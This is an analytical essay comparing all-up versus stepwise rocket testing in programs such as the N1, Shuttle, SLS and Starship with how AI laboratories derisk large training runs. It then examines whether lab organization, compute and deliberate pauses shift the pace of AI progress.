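F. A. Speer, who evaluated flights at Marshall, said after the fifth launch that flight testing had not required any major unexpected design changes. If he was right, an all-up Saturn I would probably have worked too, and the four partial flights mostly confirmed what the ground tests had shown.

It is less clear that those flights delayed NASA much. The first complete rocket, the fifth to fly, was launched 27 months after the first. Ten of those months fell between the fourth and fifth flights, while the earlier gaps were four to seven months. The fifth rocket had a new hydrogen-burning second stage, a longer first stage and more powerful engines. NASA may have been waiting for this hardware, in which case it probably could not have flown a complete Saturn I much sooner.

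### The N1 and the Space Shuttle

The Soviet Union built the N1 to send cosmonauts to the moon, and flew it with all its stages live from the first launch, on 21 February 1969. The first stage had 30 engines, which engineers never fired together on the ground because the program had no test stand for the complete stage. They test-fired a sample from each batch of engines and installed others that had never run. A fire ended the first flight after about a minute. In July 1969 the second rocket fell back and destroyed its launch pad. The third, in 1971, rolled out of control, and the fourth, in November 1972, failed a few seconds before its first stage was due to finish firing. The Soviet Union stopped the program in 1974. The flight-count model allowed for only one defect in each stage, but the N1's first stage had several, and engineers needed an average of 15 months between launches. None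 of the four flights tested the upper stages, so making them live had no benefit.

NASA took all-up testing further with the Space Shuttle, a winged orbiter that rode to space on a large fuel tank and two solid-fuel boosters. Its designers had intended pilots to land the orbiter, and the first launch, on 12 April 1981, carried two astronauts, John Young and Robert Crippen. By then engineers had fired the main engines for more than 100,000 seconds in total, run three of them together on a test stand, and fired the boosters on the ground. They had also released a test orbiter from a carrier aircraft to practice landings.

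The first Shuttle flight succeeded, but the pressure wave from the boosters' ignition was stronger than engineers had predicted and bent supports in the orbiter's nose, and 16 heat-protection tiles fell off. NASA flew three more test flights and launched commercial satellites on the fifth mission, in November 1982, 19 months after the first. The first flight had itself come about three years later than NASA originally planned, mainly because of trouble with the engines and tiles. The early successes were poor evidence of safety, because in 1986 a faulty joint in one of the boosters destroyed Challenger on the Shuttle's 25th flight.

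### The Space Launch System and Artemis

NASA also tested its current moon rocket, the Space Launch System (SLS), all-up. On its first flight, Artemis I in November 2022, all the stages were live and the rocket sent an uncrewed Orion capsule around the moon. The capsule was not quite complete, because it lacked some of the life support equipment a crew would need.

The Space Launch System used main engines that had flown on the Shuttle and longer versions of the Shuttle's boosters. Engineers fired the whole core stage in Mississippi in January 2021, but the test stopped after about a minute. A repeat in March ran for more than eight minutes. The first flight went well, except that the capsule's heat shield lost material in an unexpected way. The second flight, Artemis II, launched with astronauts on 1 April 2026, and they returned safely from a trip around the moon. The rocket needed only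 one uncrewed flight before it carried a crew, but just over 40 months passed between the two launches.

Artemis III was then supposed to land on the moon, but on 27 February 2026 NASA changed it to a test in earth orbit and moved the landing to Artemis IV (NASA, 2026). Amit Kshatriya, NASA's associate administrator, said the flights should be "a step-by-step build-up of capability", and cited the wisdom of Apollo's designers. He wanted each step "big enough to make progress, but not so big that we take unnecessary risk".

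NASA still plans to build up the missions one at a time, as it did in Apollo when it tested the lunar module in earth orbit on Apollo 9, but it has not returned to stage-by-stage testing. It also canceled a larger upper stage for the SLS, partly so that later flights would use nearly the same rocket. Bloomberg Government's *NASA Shakes Up Moon Mission With More Tests, Scrapped Upgrade* (2026) reported that NASA kept its 2028 landing date despite the extra flight. The flight need not delay the landing if the landers are on the critical path, because NASA can fly the SLS while their builders finish them.

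NASA (2026) announced on 23 October that four astronauts are due to spend 14 days in orbit on Artemis III, docking with test versions of Blue Origin's Blue Moon lander and then SpaceX's Starship. Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026) gives a launch date of mid-2027, after a tanking test at the end of 2026. Before astronauts can land, both companies must land on the moon without a crew, and SpaceX must also refuel Starship in orbit, according to the Miami Herald. In its February plan, NASA (2026) expected to launch a second landing mission by late 2028 and about one a year after that.

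Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, called flying more often than every three years an "imperative" and said the launch rate directly affected safety, according to Fox 26 Houston's *NASA announces changes to Artemis program amid Artemis II delays*. In an interview described in Infobae's *El jefe de la NASA detalló la nueva estrategia* (2026), he said that for now he cared more about launching big rockets at least once a year than about whether the landers were ready.

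One part of the October plan does not fit Kshatriya's principle well. NASA is considering either the current upper stage for Artemis IV or a stretched version of the Centaur V, which flies on another rocket. If NASA chose the Centaur, the SLS would first fly with that stage on a crewed mission. Mueller's 1963 rule required two successful flights of the rocket before it carried a crew.

### Starship

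SpaceX flies Starship early and expects to lose some of the vehicles. The rocket is 407 feet tall, and both of its stages are meant to land and fly again. Before the first launch of the complete rocket, on 20 April 2023, SpaceX had flown prototypes of the upper stage alone and fired 31 of the booster's 33 engines together for a few seconds at about half power.

Starship dug a crater under the pad on its first launch, several engines failed, the stages never separated, and the rocket blew up after about four minutes. SpaceX lost both stages on each of the next two flights, although both flights got further. On the fourth, in June 2024, both stages made controlled splashdowns. Progress after that was uneven, and SpaceX lost the upper stage on three flights in a row in the first half of 2025. Another upper stage exploded on a test stand that June.

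The latest version of Starship first flew on 22 May 2026. Spaceflight Now's *Musk praises “epic” Super Heavy-Starship launch* (2026) reports that one booster engine shut down early on the way up and others failed to run properly on the way back. *SpaceX launches Starship on successful test flight* (Cameron and Kovac, 2026) counts the July flight as the second success in a row "after years of botched tests", although the booster exploded when it hit the water. The first successful orbital flight came only in September, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Starship Catch Brings First Upper-Stage Recovery*.

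Starship's fifteenth flight began on 13 November 2026. The upper stage released 26 working satellites and circled the earth 14 times, and the launch tower caught it when it returned after 22.5 hours. This was the first tower catch of a Starship upper stage (Aviation Week, *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch*, 2026). The booster had run low on fuel on its way back, missed its own catch and exploded over the Gulf of Mexico.

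Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that this loss would not change the timeline for flying reusable Starships often. In a post quoted in Hot Air's *Here's Why the Flight 15 Booster Catch Was Abandoned* (2026), he said the early boosters were out of date because improved designs were already in production or on the test stand. Musk has an obvious interest in playing down a failure, and IBTimes UK reported that SpaceX had not yet established whether the next flight would be delayed. But his reasoning is sound up to a point, because losing a rocket matters less when its replacement is nearly finished.

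SpaceX can work this way partly because it has a lot of money. Business Today's *SpaceX Starship's 15th test flight* puts the company's own spending on Starship at $15 billion or more, on top of about $3.2 billion that NASA has committed. Even so, the lander is late. NASA was aiming to land astronauts in 2024 when it chose Starship in 2021.

### Comparing the programs

"Service" means something different for each rocket in this table, so the last column gives the event that ends the count.

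| Rocket | Live on first launch | Ground tests beforehand | Early flights | First launch to service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minuteman | All three stages and guidance | Tethered firings | First succeeded; first silo launch at the Cape exploded | 22 months, to first missiles delivered |
| Titan II | Both stages | Engine and stage firings | First succeeded despite pogo; second-stage trouble on two of the next three | 15 months, to first squadron |
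| Saturn I | First stage only | First-stage firings | All ten succeeded | 35 months, to operational status |
| N1 | All stages | No firing of the complete first stage | All four failed | Never |
| Space Shuttle | Complete vehicle with a crew | Long engine firings, booster firings and landing tests | All four test flights succeeded | 19 months, to first commercial satellites |
| SLS | All stages and an uncrewed capsule | Full-length core-stage firing | Both succeeded | 40 months, to first crew |
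| Starship | Both stages | Short booster firing at half power; upper-stage flights | First three lost both stages | About 41 months, to first working satellites in orbit |

The last column makes all-up testing look faster than it is, because the method moves much of the work to before the first launch. Minuteman took just under five years from approval to service, the Saturn I about six and the Shuttle almost eleven. The SLS took more than fifteen years from the law that mandated it to its first crewed flight. Size, money and politics affected these times as well as testing, but the times don't suggest that all-up testing makes a program quick.

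The SLS and Starship are also nearly equal in the column, although their methods were very different. SpaceX launched about once every three months, so it could learn from failures that would have stalled the SLS for years.

The value of a ground test depends on this interval. Suppose a rocket has a chance *p* of success on each launch, and that more ground testing would raise it to *q*. On average a program needs 1/*p* launches to get its first success, so with τ months between launches the extra testing saves

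τ × (1/*p* − 1/*q*)

months, minus the time it takes. Raising the chance from 50 to 90 percent avoids 2 − 1.11 = 0.89 of a launch. That is worth less than three months at Starship's pace, about 13 at the N1's and almost 36 at the pace of the SLS.

The same reasoning applies to the cost of a lost vehicle. NASA's inspector general put each of the first four Artemis launches at $4.1 billion, so avoiding 0.89 of a launch would save about $3.6 billion. If a Starship costs around $100 million to build, as some outside estimates suggest, the saving is about $89 million. SpaceX can therefore reasonably skip tests that NASA can't. The Soviet engineers had neither NASA's ground tests nor SpaceX's launch rate. They took 45 months to fly their first four N1s, while SpaceX flew its first four Starships in less than 14 months.

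The first three Saturn V launches were nearly seven months apart on average, and the first rocket and its spacecraft cost about $180 million, a large sum at the time. NASA was therefore right to test heavily on the ground before it flew everything at once. All-up testing seems to work in other programs that also test heavily on the ground or can replace a lost rocket quickly.

The evidence for this pattern is thin. The two all-up rockets in the table that failed on their first flight, the N1 and Starship, also had the least ground testing for their size. If ground testing made no difference, the chance that the two failures among the six rockets would be the two least tested is one in fifteen. But knowing that a rocket exploded makes it easier to judge its testing as poor. Including Europe's Ariane 5 also weakens the result. It flew complete on its first launch in 1996, after years of ground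 tests, and a software error destroyed it within a minute. The chance that the two least-tested rockets would both be among the failures then rises to one in seven.

The programs also differed in much more than testing. The N1 was short of money, and Starship might have ended the same way if SpaceX had run out of money in 2023. The comparison with stage-by-stage testing is even weaker, because the Saturn I is the only rocket in the table that was tested that way. The Saturn I never failed, but ELDO also tested Europa I stage by stage, and none of its multistage flights succeeded.

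## How AI laboratories choose between stepwise and full-scale training runs

All-up rockets did best when their builders tested heavily on the ground or could replace a lost rocket quickly. AI laboratories face a similar choice when they train a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They can test each design change on small models first, or put many untested changes into one large run. A full-scale run can occupy tens of thousands of processors for months, so even a rich laboratory can afford only a few. In the accounts below, the laboratories explain their choices without mentioning Apollo, so the comparison is only an analogy.

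During training, a model reads text in short pieces called tokens and predicts each next one. Software then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve the predictions. The average error is called the loss. Laboratories measure the computation used in training, called compute, in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

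### Testing one change at a time

Hugging Face, a company that trains and hosts open AI models, gives the cautious rule in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025): "Never change anything unless you've tested that it helps." Engineers start from a design that already works, train one small model with a single change and another without it, and keep the change if it helps. The improved design becomes the baseline for the next test. People in the field often call these tests, done at small or medium scale before the full-scale run, derisking runs.

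A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. To try to catch this, Microsoft AI trains models of several sizes, which it calls a scaling ladder, with and without the change (*MAI-Thinking-1*, 2026). The smallest has 12 layers and uses 365 million parameters for each token, while the largest has 78 layers and uses 35.6 billion. The number of layers determines the other main dimensions, so engineers don't have to choose them again at each size. The width, for example, is always 256/3 times the number of layers.

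Microsoft AI tested its arrangement of experts, the specialized parts of its model, against an alternative. The alternative needed about 3 percent less arithmetic to reach the same loss, but it ran less efficiently on the company's hardware and was about 18 percent worse when measured by training time, so Microsoft kept its own design. The largest model in this test used roughly a thousandth of the compute of the final run.

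Microsoft also usually trained the small models on 100 to 200 tokens per parameter, but trained the final model on more than 800. The small models were therefore not quite scaled-down copies of the final one, a little like test rockets flown with water in their upper stages.

### Predicting the large run

Small runs can also predict how well the large one will do. The usual formula is a power law,

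*L* = *A* × *C*^(−*α*) + *E*

where *L* is the final loss, *C* is the compute, and *E* is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. Engineers estimate *A*, *α* and *E* from the small runs.

Suppose three runs use 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and finish with losses of 2.00, 1.70 and 1.49. The first tenfold increase cut the loss by 0.30 and the second by 0.21, which is 0.7 times as much. Under the power law, this ratio stays the same for each further tenfold increase. The next two should therefore cut the loss by about 0.15 and 0.10, so a run with 10,000 units should finish at 1.24. In this example, *A* and *E* are both 1 and *α* is about 0.155. This *α* is realistic, because *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), which surveys published scaling laws, gives about 0.154 for the part of the loss that compute can remove.

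The same curve can also be used to measure the benefit of a design change. If the 100-unit run had used a new design and finished at 1.47 instead of 1.49, the old design would have needed about 131 units to match it. Microsoft would call this an efficiency gain of 1.31.

These predictions are sensitive to small errors. If the third run had finished at 1.50 instead of 1.49, the predicted loss at 10,000 units would have been 1.28 instead of 1.24. On the original curve, a loss of 1.28 takes about 3,900 units, so an error of 0.01 in one small run would make the large run look as if it had wasted 60 percent of its compute. Laboratories can reduce this problem by training more small models.

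The best-known prediction of this kind is OpenAI's for GPT-4, released in March 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it was not feasible to tune such a large model extensively, so the company developed methods that behaved the same way at every size. It then predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run started, without looking at partial results, and it was accurate.

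OpenAI also used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems. It left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. Other abilities were harder to predict. On one reasoning task, larger models had done worse than smaller ones, and GPT-4 reversed the trend. A laboratory can therefore predict a model's loss accurately and still be wrong about what the model can do.

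Meta extrapolated almost as far for Llama 3, its 2024 model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports test runs of up to 10²² FLOPs for a final run of 3.8 × 10²⁵, which is 3,800 times as large. From the small runs, Meta estimated that it should train a model with 402 billion parameters, and it trained one with 405 billion. Meta's forecast of one benchmark score was only slightly too low.

### Keeping the full run going

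Small runs can't show every problem that comes from using thousands of processors at once. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that training on up to 16,000 graphics processors (GPUs) stopped 466 times in 54 days, or about once every 2.8 hours. Of these interruptions, 419 were unexpected, and confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78 percent of those. By comparison, Meta's jobs on 1,024 GPUs failed about every 7.9 hours, according to *TrainMover* (2024).

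A run of that length would practically never finish if it had to start over after each failure. Laboratories regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model and the state of its training, and restart from the last one after a failure. Each failure loses on average half the time between checkpoints, plus the time needed to restart. If Meta had saved every ten minutes and taken six minutes to restart, it would have lost 11 minutes out of every 167, or about 7 percent. Those two settings are hypothetical, but the result is consistent with Meta's report that it spent more than 90 percent of the elapsed time on useful training. Engineers had to intervene significantly only three times.

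The loss spiked several times early in Microsoft's final run, which used 30 trillion tokens. The spikes coincided with too many tokens going to a few of the model's 512 experts. The loss recovered each time, and the company finished the run without changing any settings.

### YOLO runs

Some researchers skip most of the small tests. Jason Wei, who worked at OpenAI, described the practice in a statement that Latent Space's *The 10,000x Yolo Researcher Metagame* reprints. He called it a "yolo run", from "you only live once", and wrote that it "directly implements an ambitious new model without extensively de-risking individual components". The researcher relies mostly on intuition to choose the settings. (Microsoft also calls its training software YOLO, for "You Only Launch Once", but the company tests its changes step by step.)

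Wei argues that yolo runs can save time. Changing one thing at a time is reliable but slow, especially if researchers want to know how the parts affect one another. He had repeatedly seen a colleague make a yolo run work on the first or second try and produce a leading model when everyone else was stuck.

Suppose a laboratory has ten changes to test, and testing each one takes three small runs that together use 1.1 percent of the full run's compute. Testing all ten individually uses 11 percent. Testing every pair adds about 50 percent, and testing every possible combination would take more compute than eleven full runs, so no laboratory can test all the interactions. But if each change has a 90 percent chance of being sound, ten untested changes have only about a one in three chance of all being sound, and Wei warned that a single bad setting can ruin the run.

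His evidence is weaker than his enthusiasm suggests, because researchers remember the gambles that worked. Latent Space quotes him as saying he follows the one-at-a-time rule "quite religiously" himself. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, Wei adds that a colleague might do better at yolo runs because he had built the codebase. If so, the successful runs depended on years of earlier tests, few of them on the new model.

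Reka, a startup, made yolo runs because it had little compute. It did very few short test runs and changed many things at once. Yi Tay, its chief scientist, said that larger companies train models of about 1, 8, 64 and 300 billion parameters in turn and keep the best ideas at each step. Reka had about 20 employees, at most five of them working on pre-training, and was short of processors until December 2023. It released a 21-billion-parameter model in February 2024 and a larger one in April. Tay said that the runs "fortunately turned out well".

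NASA also adopted all-up testing partly because it was short of money, but Mueller could still pay for years of ground tests. Reka had to cut the small tests, so it was closer to the position of the Soviet engineers who launched the N1 without ever firing its complete first stage on the ground.

### Where the compute goes

Most laboratories seem to spend far more on preparation than on the final run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compare three companies:

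| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The remaining money paid for derisking runs, but also for basic research, producing synthetic training data, and models that the companies never released. Epoch AI, the research institute that published the comparison, took its figures for the two Chinese companies from documents they published before selling shares, but based OpenAI's total on press reports of papers shown to investors. It also had to guess how OpenAI spread some of its research costs over several years. MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent without its video model, whose training cost is very uncertain.

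Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the leaders could spend less on experiments because it can learn from others what works. MiniMax fits this idea but Z.ai doesn't, so the evidence from three companies is inconclusive.

Smaller projects vary even more. Dobson reports in *What training a world-class LLM looks like* that Hugging Face used more than 160,000 GPU-hours on tests and debugging for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. That was more than half the cost of the final run, which was still the largest single expense. Thomson Reuters, by contrast, puts the final run of its own large model at under $450,000 and the whole development at about $40 million. That total includes staff and reusable research, so it is a poor guide to how much compute went to tests.

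Testing likewise accounted for about half of Marshall's labor and material costs on the Saturn project. In both fields, the large test that the public sees is only part of the total cost of testing.

### A smaller run for GPT-5

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, shows how the need for experiments can limit the size of a training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than its predecessor, although each earlier generation had used far more than the one before.

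The two main parts of training are pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, and post-training, in which it learns to answer questions and solve problems. Until about September 2024, most laboratories used a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New post-training methods then made it possible to reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of improved post-training could match what had previously taken $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training.

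OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but it scaled post-training on a smaller one. Epoch AI thinks it did so because the larger model would have needed more experiments, more compute to run them and more training data than OpenAI could get in time, while competitors were pressing it to release something. OpenAI has not confirmed this explanation, and the lower cost of running a smaller model for customers may also have been a reason. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had learned how to scale the new methods.

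GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but OpenAI ran more experiments to develop it. GPT-5's total development probably still used more compute, because OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

### Large runs that failed or disappointed

Laboratories rarely publish their failures, so the record is thin and probably makes large runs look safer than they are. The clearest recent admission is *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from Magic, a small company that builds coding models. It reports that Magic's first attempts to scale up, in late 2024, "kept blowing up in a wide variety of ways". The company stopped to fix its software and its rules for choosing settings at each size.

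Magic now works in steps. It tests every change on three models that span a hundredfold range of compute, and keeps the change if a power law fitted to the results suggests that it will help at scale. Every few weeks it trains a model at a tenth of full scale, and every few months it makes a full-scale run. Magic found that many changes that improved tiny models did not help large ones. Using test data it chose itself, the company says its recipe became about 500 times more efficient between late 2024 and September 2026, with most of the gain in the last few months.

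Hugging Face restarted its SmolLM3 training run after 1 trillion of the planned 11 trillion tokens. The restart wasted at most about 9 percent of a full run, a much smaller loss than that of a rocket.

Other runs finished but did not meet expectations. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4.5 was probably OpenAI's attempt at GPT-5, but the company released it under the lesser name. Epoch AI also notes that Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's training compute without clearly beating the best competing models. Neither case is evidence of a technical failure, since the designs may have been less useful at that size than the companies hoped.

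### Where the comparison with Apollo holds

The usual AI practice is closer to Mueller's plan than to the stage-by-stage testing it replaced. Engineers test the parts at small scale, then use the complete design in the first full-scale run. As with the Saturn V, full-scale tests are few, and some faults appear only when all the parts run together. Magic's failed scale-ups and the frequent interruptions of Llama 3's training are examples.

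Stepwise testing is much cheaper for a laboratory than it was for NASA. Runs at a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of full scale add 11 percent to the cost of the final one. In the simple model, a Saturn V with no defects used 75 percent more hardware when flown stage by stage than when flown all-up. A laboratory can also run many small tests at the same time, while NASA had to fly its tests one after another. The case for skipping steps is therefore weaker in AI, unless the laboratory is very short of compute or the small tests are misleading.

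Going step by step also makes problems easier to diagnose. If a rocket's second stage fails to ignite, engineers at least know where to start looking. If a training run with ten simultaneous changes has a disappointing loss, the cause could be any of those changes, or two that work badly together.

The comparison is weakest on the consequences of failure. Engineers can't stop a rocket halfway to orbit to repair an engine, but a laboratory can pause a training run, return to an earlier checkpoint and continue. Meta changed the mix of training data while Llama 3 was in progress, adding more mathematics and more non-English text. A laboratory can also abandon a run as soon as the loss looks wrong and reuse its processors for the next attempt, whereas NASA used up a whole Saturn V on every test, even when the flight succeeded.

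Training runs also carry no crew, so laboratories don't need an equivalent of two successful flights before they try the next step. Training can still be dangerous, and Magic says its planned safety policy will include requirements for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training.

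## Whether organizational practice shifts AI timelines

A laboratory's choices about testing and training affect when its next model appears, but they may have much less effect on when AI as a whole reaches a given level. Apollo was a single program, so a month's delay on its critical path delayed the landing by a month. Several companies build leading AI models at once, so if one loses a month, another may reach the same point a few weeks after the first would have.

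AI also has no agreed endpoint, whereas people agreed on what would count as a moon landing and could see when it happened. AI forecasters have to choose their own milestones, and people could argue for years about whether AI had reached one.

A scale is the easiest substitute for a definite milestone. Epoch AI combines the results of dozens of tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. The index shows how fast models are improving, but nobody knows how many points separate today's models from any particular milestone.

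### The view that organization moves dates

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, says it built its Colossus data center in Memphis in only 122 days in 2024. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that the time between starting a project and releasing a product grows with every tenfold increase in compute. If so, a company that builds quickly should gain more as projects get bigger. But xAI also had to raise the money and get the chips, so the speed of the build is evidence that money matters as well as management.

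Google merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023, and its Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on the index in March 2025. The merger may have helped by ending duplicated work and pooling processors, but there is no way to test how Google would have done without it.

Meta's experience suggests that a rich company can lose time through poor organization. Meta could afford as much compute as almost any company, yet its Llama 4 models disappointed in 2025, and it then started again with a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. It is much harder to tell whether the new group made up any of the lost time, because Meta was also spending heavily on researchers and chips.

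In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Such a program could put one office in charge and pool several companies' processors, so any time it saved would come partly from organization and partly from compute.

The most direct evidence comes from 2026, when companies deliberately slowed down. OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, for just over two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, then called on the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer,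 mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He thought "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, if companies used the time to make the models safer. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him.

That autumn, Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment and related projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. After training a new leading model, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a complete halt but proposed a legal speed limit on using AI to improve AI. He wants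 the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. The company had already mentioned the delay in its share sale filing on 26 October, and it released two new models on 9 November. The article still concludes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk.

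The pauses show that managers can choose to go slower. They are weaker evidence that managers can make AI arrive sooner, or that a delay at one company delays the whole field.

### The view that compute, money and shared ideas set the pace

The rival view rests on the frontier's steady advance even as the leading company kept changing. The best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI. A second analysis, starting in September 2024, gives 14 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year, but the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the median leading model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

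The faster pace began at roughly the time OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, in September 2024. Reasoning models account for the 14 points a year, while other models have improved by only 6. This was the most important new method of the period, and it sped up progress across the industry, but OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, held the lead for just over three months because competitors soon had reasoning models too.

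Models from outside the leading American companies aren't far behind either. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The gap can be wider in particular fields, such as cybersecurity, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model six to seven months behind in October 2026.

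Competitors with different managers, and often fewer chips, are close behind the leading AI company, which suggests that its management methods are not the main cause of its progress. But they are close partly because they can follow. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes how Chinese laboratories train on the answers of American models, adopt efficiency gains that others have already proven, and buy the same training material more cheaply. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow.

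Compute may also determine how fast researchers develop new ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of task that an AI system can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In the model, longer tasks require more training compute and better algorithms, and finding better algorithms requires experiments that also use compute. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of task length. This result depends heavily on the assumption that compute is the only input to research. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is disputed and that it rules out software improving itself ever faster without more chips.

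### What a pause or a lag is worth

At 14 to 15 points a year, it is easy to convert time into points on the index:

| Delay or lead | Length | Points on the index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's pause in training Astra | Just over two weeks | About 0.6 |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least six weeks | About 1.7 |
| Median time a model stays in the lead | Seven weeks | About 2 |
| o1's lead | Just over three months | About 4 |
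| Open models' average lag | Four months | About 5 |
| Chinese models' average lag | Seven months | 8 to 9 |
| The slowdown Amodei hopes for | One to two years | 14 to 30 |

The first two rows are upper limits, because they assume that all progress stopped during the pause. Both companies kept doing research.

The index is too imprecise to measure effects this small. Epoch AI scores o1 at 142.7, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 140.9 to 143.7, almost 3 points wide. A two-week pause would correspond to about a fifth of that width. Many of the 17 changes of leader may have been close to ties.

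The trend rate is also only an average. Epoch AI directly measured an 8-point gap between open and closed models, but at the trend rate a four-month lag should produce a gap of about 5 points. Eight points in four months would be 24 points a year. Either the frontier sped up in 2026, or a few large releases widened the gap for part of the period.

It is tempting to read the lags as a measure of how well each laboratory is run, but they also depend on how much compute it has. A rough calculation shows how much. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect estimates that the number of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and that the compute needed to reach a given level in pretraining falls to a third each year. Multiplied together, these are worth about ten times as much compute every year. Suppose a laboratory knows everything the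 leader knows and is just as well run, but has only 1/*k* of its compute. It then trails the leader by

log₁₀ *k* years.

A follower with half the leader's compute is 0.30 years behind, or about three and a half months. With a tenth, it is a year behind. A lag of four months corresponds to a little less than half the leader's compute.

The formula also applies to waste. A laboratory that has as much compute as the leader but wastes half of it on badly chosen experiments and failed runs also falls three and a half months behind. Wasting a fifth puts it about five weeks behind. The index would show the same lag for a small, well-run laboratory and a large, badly run one, and companies don't publish enough about their compute for outsiders to tell the two cases apart. The median lead of seven weeks corresponds to only 36 percent more compute than the runner-up, so ordinary differences in budgets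 could account for most leads.

A national project would benefit in the same way. If it pooled the compute of three equal laboratories, it would gain about six months, but only once. It would also lose whatever the laboratories would have learned by trying different things.

The index counts a model only when outsiders can test it, so a cautious release policy appears as slower progress. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that this probably gave up much of a several-month lead.

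### One company's pause and the whole frontier

How much a company's pause delays the frontier depends on how close its competitors are. If the leader is *l* weeks ahead of the runner-up and pauses for *p* weeks, the frontier is delayed by the smaller of *p* and *l*. If the lead is seven weeks, a six-week pause delays the frontier by six weeks, and a year-long pause delays it by only seven. A pause by a company that isn't leading doesn't delay the frontier.

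AI companies know that even short delays matter when competitors are close behind. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) argues that every week a company holds back lets competitors win over its customers, investors and best researchers. OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

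The calculation assumes that the runner-up would keep its pace if the leader slowed down, but followers may not be able to. If imitation is worth six months to Chinese laboratories and American companies hold their models back six months longer, the Chinese laboratories must wait six months longer for new models to learn from. ChinaTalk therefore expects release delays to leave the true gap about the same, or even widen it. It expects limits on American companies' compute to use up part of their lead, but probably not all of it.

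The Soviet N1 kept failing, so NASA had no close competitor by 1969, and a delay at NASA delayed the first landing by the same amount. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a delay agreed to by the leading companies or required of all of them by law. This is why Amodei's proposals depend on coordination, and why Anthropic could not gain the year or two he hopes for on its own.

### Faster coding and slower releases

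AI tools can now do a large part of the work of building AI, which could make differences in organization matter less or much more. Early evidence comes from software development in general. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and matched those who adopted AI tools with similar ones who hadn't. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40 percent. Agents that write code in conversation with the developer brought the total increase to 140 percent, and agents that work on their own brought it to 180 percent.

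The gains shrank on the way to a finished product. The developers started only 50 percent more projects and released 30 percent more software, according to MIT Sloan. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. They attribute the smaller gains to the steps people still do. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so the two are strong complements, and more of one helps little without more of the other.

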